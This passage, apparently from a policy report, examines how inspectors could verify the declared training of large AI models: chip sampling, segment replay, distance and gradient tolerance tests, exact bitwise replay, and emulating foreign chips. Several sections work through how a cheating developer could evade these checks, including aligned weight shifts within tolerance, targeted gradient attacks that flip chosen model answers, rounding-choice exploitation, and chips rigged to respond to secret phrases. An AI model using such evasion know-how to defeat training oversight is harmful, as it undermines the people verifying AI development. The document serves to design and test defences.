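In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues point out that if inspections deter all cheating, an inspector paid per inspection does best to report success without replaying anything, which removes the deterrent. They propose that trainers plant harmless deviations in some segments and that the inspector be paid for each one it finds. A rival state has its own reasons to inspect carefully, but a regulator that hires contractors could use this method to confirm that they replayed the 30 segments.

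### How many chips to inspect

Weight snapshots require sampling of a different kind. Before replaying anything, the inspector has to find a chip that took part in the forbidden run and still holds the hash of a snapshot from it. Shavit calculates how many chips the inspector must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−rT_m))) × T_m / T

- p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants.
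- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the inspected party owns.
- r is the average number of snapshots that a chip takes per day.
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.

This is the same formula as the one for segments, but with a different value for the false share. A run of size H that lasts T days needs at least H/aT chips, so H/aTC is the minimum share of the party's chips that took part. The factor 1 − e^(−rT_m) is the chance that such a chip took at least one snapshot during the period. This chance is 95% for a 30-day period with a snapshot every ten days on average. The last factor, T_m/T, accounts for the inspections being spread over the length of the run.

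Shavit assumes that the forbidden run uses each of its chips at full speed, which minimizes the number of chips involved and so makes the run harder to find. Shavit also assumes that the inspector knows of every chip and can sample from all of them. The calculation covers only runs of at least 2H operations, because a snapshot from the first H operations could also have come from a run that stopped before exceeding H. To catch smaller excesses, an inspector can set H at half the legal limit.

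The table shows Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection, with H100 chips and runs spread over a year. The last two rows are projections for larger models trained the same way as Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model.

| Run to be caught | FLOP | Chips needed for one year | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips owned | Inspections a year, 10 million chips owned |
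|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of chips the inspector must examine grows with the number the owner has, because a run of a given size needs a fixed number of chips, and these become a smaller share of the stock as the owner buys more. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, the inspector has to examine about a quarter as many chips each year as the owner has, regardless of the size of the stock. Larger runs are much easier to find.

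Several companies might each lend a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government forces them to. To account for this, Shavit treats all the chips in the world as one stock. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and the rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is Shavit's guess. The estimate also excludes the staff and chips needed to replay the training behind each snapshot.

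A cheater gains little by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Using fewer chips for longer puts each chip through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time leaves the total number of snapshots unchanged but spreads them over more chips, which makes detection more likely.

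### What overhead would be acceptable

Shavit identifies three sources of ongoing overhead: pausing for checkpoints and snapshots, storing transcripts, and running the replays. All three probably grow in proportion to the inspected party's total computing. Shavit considers an overhead of 1% much easier to accept than 20%, and warns, based on the history of arms control, that the strictest possible checks between states may make compliance less likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects the inspecting party to have much less computing than the inspected party. It rates partial re-running as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

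With a budget of 1% of the example run, the inspector could replay nine segments of 1,000 steps, which would catch a 10% falsification about 61% of the time. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the same budget would allow 86 replays, which would almost certainly catch a 10% falsification and would catch a 1% falsification 58% of the time. Closer checkpoints therefore look like the cheapest improvement available, and the inspected party would mainly have to buy more disks.

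## Exact match or tolerance

At the end of a replay, the inspector can either require a bitwise match or accept any difference up to a tolerance. For a bitwise match, the inspected party must fix or record everything that affects rounding, from software versions to the order in which chips add up their gradients. A tolerance avoids most of that work but gives a dishonest party some room to alter the weights.

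Requiring an exact match also simplifies the comparison, because the inspector can hash its result and check it against the committed hash. The inspected party then doesn't have to hand over the checkpoint at the end of the segment. If the inspector allows a tolerance, it needs that checkpoint to compare the weights with its own.

### The distance test

Jia and colleagues chose a tolerance for proof-of-learning. Their inspector treats a checkpoint as a long list of numbers and measures how far the replayed weights w′ lie from the declared weights w. With the most familiar measure of distance, the test is

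d = √((w₁′ − w₁)² + (w₂′ − w₂)² + …) ≤ ε

This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to millions or billions. The inspector sets the threshold ε above the rounding noise it measured in honest replays and far below the distance between two independently trained models.

A single distance reveals little about how the differences are spread across the weights. The Euclidean distance is 1 whether a million weights each differ by 0.001 or one weight differs by 1 and the rest match exactly. Rounding noise tends to look like the first case, and deliberate tampering may look like the second.

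### What a tolerance concedes

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments. A cheat trains each segment as declared, but before saving the checkpoint shifts the weights by a distance ε that is within the tolerance, always in the same direction. An inspector who replays a segment starts from the declared checkpoint, which includes the earlier shifts, so the inspector finds only the latest shift and passes the segment. Every segment could pass this way, even though the final weights would be 1,000ε from where honest training would have taken them.

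Honest noise builds up much more slowly because it points in a different direction each time. If n independent errors each have length ε, the average squared length of their sum is nε², since the terms that depend on the angles between them average to zero. The sum therefore typically has length √n × ε, or about 32ε for 1,000 segments.

If the inspector set ε at the largest single-step gap in Jia and colleagues' experiments, about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models, 1,000 shifts of that size in the same direction would cover roughly the whole distance. Honest noise over the same number of steps would cover about 3% of it.

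The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Later training neither undoes nor magnifies a shift. In practice, a shift that raises the loss will tend to be pulled back, while training can also amplify small differences.
- The cheat can use the full tolerance. In practice, the inspector's replay adds rounding noise of its own, so the cheat has to leave a margin.
- Honest noise is as large as ε and independent from one segment to the next. An inspector would normally set ε higher than typical noise, and two kinds of chip may differ in a consistent way.
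- Distance measures how much a cheat can achieve. A long shift in a useless direction changes nothing of interest, while a short one might be enough to alter the model's answer to a particular question.

An inspector could look for aligned shifts by keeping the differences from all its replays and checking whether they point the same way. If the cheat responded by making every shift perpendicular to all the others, the total shift would fall back to about 32ε. But a slight alignment, too weak to distinguish from the noise, would still move the weights further.

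### Comparing gradients instead of weights

The inspector in *OVIG* also allows a tolerance, but applies it to gradients. After replaying a segment, it calculates the gradient twice on the same batch, once at the replayed weights and once at the declared weights, and compares the two number by number. It sets a separate limit at each of 23 points in the distribution of differences, including the median and the 90th percentile, which makes it hard to hide a large change in a few weights. Each limit used in audits is three times the largest difference found in honest replays on ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.

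Experiments with this test covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. In one experiment, 200 of 1,000 segments were altered using four shortcuts that a dishonest contractor might take: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precise numbers, and altering the input data. The test rejected all 200 altered segments and none of the others. The differences in the altered segments were typically between 700 and two million times the limit.

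A harder trial used an attacker who knew the limits. At each step, the attacker added a small extra gradient designed to change the model's answers to selected questions, and made it as large as the test would allow. Without any test, this changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. Under the gradient test, it changed none. When the inspector instead used a version of the distance test, the result depended heavily on the length of the segments:

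| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of targeted answers changed despite the distance test, by segment length*

Rounding noise grows over a longer segment, so the inspector has to raise ε, which lets an attacker deviate further without being detected. Under a distance test, closer checkpoints therefore allow a tighter threshold, and they also let the inspector sample more segments with the same amount of computing.

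Testing the finished model cannot replace either check. In a further experiment, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted in both ResNet-152 and Qwen3-4B, while overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The gradient test still leaves some room for drift. Over an attack of only 100 training steps, the largest changes that passed moved the median target about one part in 70,000 of the way to a different answer. If the changes kept adding up at that rate, half of the targets would flip after about seven million steps. That is far more than OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, but an attacker with fewer targets might need fewer steps. Most of the experiments trained only about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, a small part of the model, and no one has shown that the limits hold for a large run that trains all of a model's weights.

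A tolerance can also cause false alarms. Before the threefold safety margin was added, up to 0.43% of honest steps fell outside the limits. With the margin, none did in most trials, but 1.1% did in one case where the limits came from a different dataset. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per segment, an inspector who replays 300 honest segments has a 26% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

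Srivastava and colleagues showed in 2024 that exact matches were possible even between different GPU models. Their trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The differences between chips lie in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding nearly always removes them. Rounding fails when a value falls close to a rounding boundary. If one chip gets 1.4999 and another gets 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these values, and the inspector rounds them the same way.

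With this method, Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The results matched exactly across three Nvidia GPU models (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the inspector's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main drawback is the size of the log. Even after compression, GPT-2 needed about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a run like OPEN-1B would produce about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. The inspector had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but the trainer can't tell in advance which values will need correcting. Srivastava and colleagues left the case of training across many chips to future work.

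The log also gives the trainer a little freedom. If 25 values in a step are borderline, the trainer can pick the result it prefers from 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations of rounding. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk because every option still comes from the declared data and settings. In their experiments, rounding differences changed the model much less than shuffling the training data did. They did not test a trainer who exploited this freedom.

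### Exact replay in production

The best evidence that exact replay works on large models comes from ByteDance, which uses it to find faulty chips. Some GPUs occasionally produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the resulting crashes or jumps in the loss look like software bugs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that returns to a recent checkpoint and gives two halves of the cluster the same data. Healthy halves produce identical bits. The system hashes the numbers passed between groups of chips, and any mismatch shows which group contains the faulty chip. Engineers then replay the failed step on that group and a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until they find the chip.

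The system had found 40 faulty GPUs by mid-2026. Standard hardware tests had missed more than 60% of them. The first stage takes fewer than 100 training steps. In tests with models of 50 and 150 billion weights on 128 and 512 GPUs, it slowed training by less than 4%.

To make this work, ByteDance had to remove or record every other source of variation:

- It stores the seeds of all random choices.
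- It rewrote operations in which cores added their results in whatever order they finished.
- It turned off autotuning, in which software tries several kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU) and keeps the fastest.
- It fixed the pattern in which chips combine their gradients. Network software normally changes this pattern when a link fails or slows down, which changes the order of addition.
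- It fixed the order of processing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks.

These settings stay on throughout ordinary training, because a replay could not otherwise reproduce the original run. An inspected party would also have to use them from the first step, since it could not make an old run repeatable afterwards.

Exact comparison also revealed errors that a tolerance might have hidden. One faulty GPU's results were off by less than 0.001 on average. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the numbers in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. An inspector who compared only the declared loss with the replayed loss would probably miss much smaller manipulations.

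ByteDance was checking its own machines, with full access to the software and no one trying to deceive it. The arithmetic would be the same for an outside inspector, although the task would be harder.

### What repeatable training costs

Software developers use words like "deterministic" for several things. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, distinguishes runs that use the same random seeds, which add little overhead, from runs that agree in every bit, which are slower. Rounding can still differ between runs that only share seeds, so an exact-match check requires the slower kind.

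Some developers also make results batch-invariant, meaning the answer for one input does not depend on how many others the chip processes at the same time. This matters when a model serves users, because the number of simultaneous requests keeps changing. It also matters in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains on it. Ordinary training uses declared batches of known size, so it can be repeatable without being batch-invariant.

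Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* reports that batch-invariant software slowed the training of a model with 276 billion weights by less than 5%. For a time the new software was faster than the old, because the company had also rewritten the communication between chips. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) reports a 25% slowdown for reinforcement learning on a single machine with eight H100s. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34% slowdown for text generation alone.

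| Source | What gives identical results | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Training, repeated on the same kind of chip | Less than 0.01% |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and text generation | "Minimal", with no figure |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Training and text generation, matched to each other | Less than 5% |
| vLLM | Training and text generation, matched to each other | 25% |
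| LMSYS | Text generation only | 34% |
| Thinking Machines | Text generation only, in an early version from 2025 | 62% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training, on different kinds of chip | About five times slower |

The figures for text generation are a poor guide to the overhead of repeatable training, where the main difficulty is calculating the gradients. Thinking Machines points to the backward pass of attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. One widely used version avoids adding numbers in an unpredictable order, but needs 40% more operations to do so. *DeepSeek-V4* describes another solution, where each core adds up its gradients separately and the chip then combines the totals in a fixed order.

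ByteDance's figure is well within the 1% overhead that Shavit considers acceptable, while 25% exceeds it. The low figures come from companies with engineers who can rewrite their kernels, and a smaller developer might have considerably higher overhead. The gap may be closing, as *Detent* (2026) reports matching training and text generation bit for bit at close to normal speed by controlling which kernels the software selects.

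### When one component breaks the match

A practical objection to exact matching is that the replay fails if any part of the system gives varying results, whether it is the general framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication software, the custom kernels or the data pipeline. Some of this is closed code that only the vendor can change. An update can also break a match that previously worked.

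*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that a language model run twice on the same input on Nvidia's GH200 chip gave identical bits at only 30% of positions. Turning on the framework's deterministic mode made no difference, because the variation came from an attention routine in one of Nvidia's libraries. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard random-number function gave different results for long inputs even with the same seed, so they had to write their own.

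In both cases the researchers found the cause and removed it. On the GH200, switching off the faulty routine made all results identical, even on different machines, and did not slow the model down.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that true nondeterminism is rare and that most variation comes from differences the operator could record. Cankaya repeatedly ran several families of language models on unmodified software and got identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips stayed the same. Most of these are fixed before the model starts, and recording the batch size takes one extra number per pass. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order, and switching to a different kernel fixed the case Cankaya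 traced.

If the operator records these details, rounding errors become evidence of how it ran the model. For instance, a major update to a mathematical library changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an operator who declared the wrong version would fail an exact check. Cankaya could predict the exact results of several Nvidia GPUs with a program running on an ordinary processor.

Cankaya tested only models that were answering prompts. Training is harder to reproduce exactly because calculating gradients involves more sums whose order can vary. Training may also use deliberate randomness. *DeepSeek-V4* describes rounding some gradients up or down at random to halve the traffic between chips, so an exact replay would need the seed for those choices too. Still, DeepSeek and ByteDance have both made large training runs repeatable.

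The objection therefore seems weak for a rule that covers only a few very large runs. It is stronger for a scheme like Shavit's, which also requires the inspected party to keep transcripts of its minor experiments. Researchers change the code for these all the time, and few would want to check every version for exact repeatability.

A developer can find most breaks early by replaying a few of its own segments during the run. If it finds one, it could report the affected segments at once, and the inspector could allow a tolerance for only those segments. If ten of 1,000 segments were affected, aligned shifts would add up to at most 10ε under the assumptions above, instead of 1,000ε.

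## Matched hardware and countries with different chips

Careful records of software and settings make a bitwise match possible on the same model of chip, but the same program usually gives slightly different results on a different model. The simplest way to replay a run exactly is therefore to use matched hardware, which means chips of the same model as those in the declared run, with the same software. A domestic regulator can probably buy or borrow such chips. If two countries each build their own chips, an inspector from one may be unable to get the other's chips, and may not trust them if it does.

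### Why the chip model changes the result

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, where each output is a long sum of products. AI chips calculate these sums in dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. The silicon fixes the order in which a Tensor Core adds a small group of products, and Nvidia has published only some of the details. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the rest for several chips by experiment.

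Before adding a group of numbers, a Tensor Core lines them up with the largest one and cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right. The A100, a 2020 chip, adds the running total and eight products as one group, then adds the next eight. The H100, from 2022, adds the running total and all 16 products as one group, and keeps one more binary digit than the A100.

Suppose the first product is 1, the second is −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸ (about four billionths) and the rest are zero. By these rules, the 1 and −1 cancel in the A100's first group, so the tiny number is kept when the second group is added, and the answer is 2⁻²⁸. The H100 lines up the tiny number with the 1 and cuts it off, so its answer is 0.

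Chips also differ in how they calculate functions such as exponentials and square roots. Cankaya found that Nvidia's chips use lookup tables specific to each design, with results up to two units off in the last binary place. Software adds to the differences, because a math library has many kernels for the same multiplication, each of which may split the sum differently, and it chooses one based on the chip and the size of the matrices.

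Cankaya ran a language model with seven billion weights on seven Nvidia products, having it process the same prompt ten times on each. Two versions of the A100 produced results that were identical in every bit. Two versions of the H100 and the later H200 also matched one another exactly. All other pairs differed, including the A100 and the A40, which both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation. An inspector might be able to replay an H100 run on H200s, but would have to test each such substitution, and Cankaya's comparison did not include training.

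Different chips of the same model gave identical results. Manufacturers switch off defective cores but leave the same number working in every chip of a given model, and the matrix units all add in the same order.

### What a matched facility has to hold

Shavit suggests building one trusted cluster for each type of training chip, and warns that maintaining such clusters may prove quite challenging. Each cluster would need:

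- Chips of the right model, in servers with suitable power and cooling.
- An interconnect that lets the chips combine gradients in the original order. For a run on Google's TPUs, this might mean part of a pod with its optical switches.
- The exact drivers, libraries and compilers. Cankaya found one minor update to Nvidia's software that left an A100's results unchanged, but the inspector can't count on that. Compilers matter because they can merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The inspected party would therefore have to supply its compiled programs as well as the source code.
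- Spare chips, cables and power supplies. A silent fault like those ByteDance found could make an honest replay fail, so the inspector needs a second set to repeat it.

These clusters would soon be out of date. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, in the first quarter of 2027 and a companion chip in the third, according to the Russian trade report *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026). *昇腾960超节点提前量产 芯模协同加速国产AI算力突围* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese summary of analysts' notes, describes a plan to release a new generation every year.

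A treaty might let inspectors reopen any run from the past five years. If Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei each released one new training chip a year, the facility would need up to 20 clusters, most of them built from chips no longer in production. A shorter deadline for inspections would reduce the number. When the operator replaces the machines that did the training, the two sides could also seal off some of the old ones. Those machines would come with the right cables and drivers, but the inspected party would already have had years to tamper with them.

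Shavit also suggests that the inspector could avoid some of the replaying by asking for evidence that only the true run should be able to provide, such as extra checkpoints between two declared ones, with loss falling steadily from each to the next. The inspected party would calculate these on its own machines, and the neutral cluster would only have to check them, so it could be much smaller. Nobody has shown that such evidence is hard to fake.

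### Who could supply the chips

A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover two sets of chips. American developers train mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Chinese developers have used Nvidia's chips too, but Huawei's are becoming a serious alternative. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its Ascend 910C supernodes, which are large groups of chips wired to work as one machine (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, if the analysts' notes summarised by 中财网 are right.

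A Chinese inspector checking an American run would probably need chips that require a US export licence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government granted licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that some were for companies the Pentagon lists as backed by China's military. A few thousand chips for a jointly guarded inspection site would be a small request by comparison.

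However, the records mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped". A US commerce official told Congress in July that very few of Nvidia's H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing also controls imports. It cleared the first H200s case by case in August, and most of each buyer's allowance has to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). An inspection site in China would therefore need permission from both governments. H200s would also be no use for matching a run on a newer generation of chips.

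Chinese companies may train some models abroad on those H200s, and an American inspector could match that hardware easily. A Chinese inspector would have more trouble matching Google's and Amazon's chips. The two companies mainly run these chips in their own data centres and rent them out, so they would have to agree to supply the machines.

An American inspector checking a run on Ascend chips would depend on Huawei. Overseas customers have been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei would control the rented machines, so they are unsuitable for the inspection itself. An inspector might still be able to use them to study how the chips round numbers, if customers can run their own low-level code on them.

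The inspector would have reason to distrust even the right chips in its own building. A chipmaker under pressure from its government could design a chip that detects a replay and returns the result the inspector hopes to see. Baker and colleagues describe untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for any check built into the chips.

The inspector could reduce the risk by drawing chips at random from the operator's racks, which would force a saboteur to rig all of them. It could also send a few to a laboratory to compare their circuits with the published design, though Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a method for doing this. Three other approaches would let an inspector get useful results without trusting the chips.

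### Keeping the declared result from the chip

Cankaya's design for an isolated audit room splits a replay between two machines. The instructor is a small device that the inspector trusts, simple enough for engineers to check its logic completely. The executor is an ordinary AI cluster that nobody has to trust. Applied to a training segment, the procedure would be:

1. The instructor receives the starting checkpoint, the batches, the code and the declared next checkpoint. It confirms that all of them match the commitment.
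2. It passes on everything except the declared next checkpoint.
3. The executor runs the segment and returns its result.
4. The instructor compares that result with the declared one.

A rigged executor cannot copy the declared result because it never receives that result. The instructor's work is simple, but there is a lot of it. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about 19 minutes to arrive over a 100-gigabit link.

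This still leaves room for two kinds of cheating. The inspected party chooses the training data, so it could hide coded instructions there for a rigged chip to reproduce a false result. It could also use chips with the same hidden fault in both the original run and the replay. If every chip of a certain model altered the gradient whenever a particular phrase appeared in a batch, a replay on matched hardware would agree with the original run in every bit, even though neither had followed the declared procedure.

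The inspector can catch some rigged chips by mixing in test calculations whose answers it already knows. A chip rigged to give wrong answers only when its input contains a secret phrase would pass these tests.

Cankaya wants each side to run its own instructor and executor and compare results. The two sides would use equipment from independent suppliers so that they are unlikely to share a fault. But chips from different makers round differently, so an exact comparison works only if one side's machines can imitate the other's rounding.

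Cankaya illustrates the arrangement with a model answering prompts. The arrangement is still a design, and nobody has tested it on training. At full scale, the executor would be a cluster large enough to hold the model, and the instructor would have to control everything that enters and leaves the cluster.

### Imitating the chip in software

An emulator is a program that reproduces another machine's behaviour. If an emulator could predict every bit of a Huawei Ascend chip's output, an American inspector could check the chip's computations on an American processor. Unlike OPEN-1B's method, emulation doesn't slow the original training run, because the inspector does the extra work.

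Badash and colleagues wrote such a program for Nvidia's Tensor Cores after testing them with specially chosen numbers. To find the order of addition, they set a group of products to large values that cancelled out, then compared the chip's result with its result when the same products were zero. If the two results matched in every bit, the chip must have added that group together before adding anything else.

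To measure precision, they had the chip add 1, −1 and a small number, halving the small number until it no longer appeared in the result. On the A100, 2⁻²⁴ still appeared but 2⁻²⁵ did not. Further tests showed that the chip cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The resulting program runs on an ordinary processor. It covers Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations and the 16-bit and 8-bit number formats common in AI. Its results matched the chips' exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices and on matrices of 4,096 × 4,096.

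The program is slow. It takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, or about three billion operations per second. An H100 at full speed is about 350,000 times faster. An average training step of OPEN-1B would take the Apple processor more than seven months. Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster but have not written one.

Cankaya's emulator covers more of a model. Besides the Tensor Cores, it emulates the chips' special functions, the way the compiler merges operations and the choice of kernel. For exponentials alone, it uses a four-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input. To predict which kernel Nvidia's library will choose, Cankaya queries the library once for each matrix shape and records the result.

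The test model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights in 36 layers. On the A100, L40, L40S and H100, the emulator exactly predicted every value in the half of a layer that processes each token separately. It also predicted all 71 million values recorded in an attention block (the other half of a layer) and a complete pass through the model on an A100.

The main exception was the H100 with short inputs. At 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one multiplication differed because Nvidia's library had switched to a closed-source kernel that the emulator does not model.

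In all these tests, a model processed input text. Training also requires gradients, optimizer updates and sums across thousands of chips, and neither emulator covers them. Some attention software for the H100 adds gradients in an order that varies between runs. No emulator could predict its results, so the inspected party would have to use the repeatable version. The mixture-of-experts models common among leading developers also remain untested, although Cankaya read the code of one and found no operation that the emulator lacked.

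Scale is a bigger problem for checking training than for checking an AI service's answers. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could check enough of a large service's answers, based on samples starting at 3,200 requests a day. A single training step on 100,000 chips involves nearly a hundred times as much arithmetic as the smallest of those samples, assuming the step lasts 10 seconds and the chips run at a third of full speed.

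The inspector could get around this by emulating only small parts of a replay. An untrusted executor would run the whole segment and save the matrices from a few steps. The inspector would then pick individual outputs at random and recalculate them on its own processor. Each output depends on only one row and one column, so recalculating 3,000 outputs from 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take about a hundredth of a second at the speed Badash and colleagues measured. If 0.1% of the outputs had been falsified, the check would catch at least one about 95% of the time. It would probably miss a fault that changed only a few numbers in an entire step.

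Neither project tested a chip from Huawei, Google or Amazon. Other researchers have analysed AMD's matrix units in the same way, so the approach probably works on other chips too. But each new design needs its own tests, and someone has to understand its software libraries. A treaty could require chipmakers to disclose the order in which their chips add numbers and how they round. The other side could then confirm these rules on a few chips instead of having to discover them.

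### Replaying on a different make of chip

The inspector could also replay the segment on its own country's chips and accept results that match within a tolerance. It would then need neither foreign chips nor an emulator, but a cheat could shift the weights within that tolerance. The replay might also catch a fault shared by all the other side's chips, if the effect was larger than ordinary rounding noise.

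Cankaya measured how much this noise can hide. In these tests, a language model ran on one type of Nvidia chip (mostly the A100), and Cankaya replayed its work on another (mostly the H100) with one setting deliberately wrong. The table gives the resulting difference as a multiple of the normal difference between the two chips. A value near 1 means the inspector could not tell the wrong setting from ordinary noise.

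| Wrong setting | While reading a prompt | While writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Number of requests processed together | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of chips sharing each multiplication | 0.90 | not tested |

An inspector with different chips could catch a large change in the calculation method but would miss smaller ones, which an exact match can reveal. Training may be easier to verify in one respect, because using a different batch changes the gradient itself. A false declaration about the batch should therefore be easier to detect than a false count of requests.

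*OVIG* measured the limits for its gradient test almost entirely on Nvidia chips, so an inspector would have to measure new limits for Ascend, TPU or Trainium chips. Nobody has shown how much honest results differ when two makes of chip each train all the weights of a very large model.

The software also has to be translated, because a developer's custom kernels for an Ascend chip will not run on an Nvidia GPU. If the results then differ by more than the tolerance, the two sides may argue over whether the declaration or the translation was wrong. Before any inspection, they could test the translated program on harmless data on both kinds of chip and agree on the tolerance.

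For rival states, the best arrangement is probably to run most replays on the other side's chips without revealing the declared result, and to emulate a few thousand outputs from each replay. The inspector could also occasionally repeat a segment on its own chips to look for large shared faults. This arrangement would require an emulator for Ascend chips that can handle gradients, and building one looks like the most useful next step.

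## Replaying a huge run on a small cluster

An inspector with the right kind of chip will still have far fewer of them than the developer had, perhaps only 1,000 to check a run on 100,000. A small cluster can repeat a large cluster's arithmetic by working through the pieces one after another, as long as it combines the results in the original order. Researchers have demonstrated this with up to four chips, so applying it to a frontier run is still an extrapolation.

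### How developers divide a run

A run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days would take a single chip about 27,000 years, and the model would not fit into its memory. Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once:

- **Data parallelism.** The cluster holds many copies of the model, and each copy processes part of the batch. The copies then add up their gradients and all make the same update.
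- **Tensor parallelism.** Several chips share each matrix multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
- **Expert parallelism.** In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts, and a small part of the model called the router decides which experts process each token.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its language models, describes combining the first three methods with context parallelism, which divides long texts among chips. Batches are also very large, commonly 30 to 80 million tokens on clusters of 10,000 GPUs, according to *ByteScale* (2025). Each copy of the model processes its share of the batch in micro-batches, adding the gradient from each to a running total.

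Most of these methods split long sums into parts. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that tensor parallelism divides the sums inside a matrix multiplication, data parallelism divides the sum of gradients over the batch, and context parallelism divides the sums in attention. A collective operation then adds the partial results from all the chips. In Nvidia's communication library, the order of addition depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and how they are connected. One cluster might add four gradients as ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ and another as (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄), so rounding can make their totals differ.

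Ordinary software can also make the training recipe depend on the number of chips. In the experiments for *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the length of the learning-rate schedule changed with the number of GPUs, so producing identical checkpoints requires exactly four GPUs.

### Doing the pieces in turn

The audit software for OPEN-1B shows how one device can stand in for a whole cluster. During most of that run, each step used 48 GPUs in six machines, and each GPU processed six micro-batches. To replay a step, the device does the following:

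1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step.
2. It calculates the gradients for the first GPU's six micro-batches and adds them up.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, in order, adding each result to a running total.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six totals in the same pairs as the cluster did. The first machine goes with the second, the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth. It then adds the first two pairs together, and finally the third.
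5. It updates the weights and compares the hash of the result with the published one.

The device keeps running totals, so it never has to hold 48 gradients at once. It can also work out which passages each GPU received, because all the data comes from a single numbered stream.

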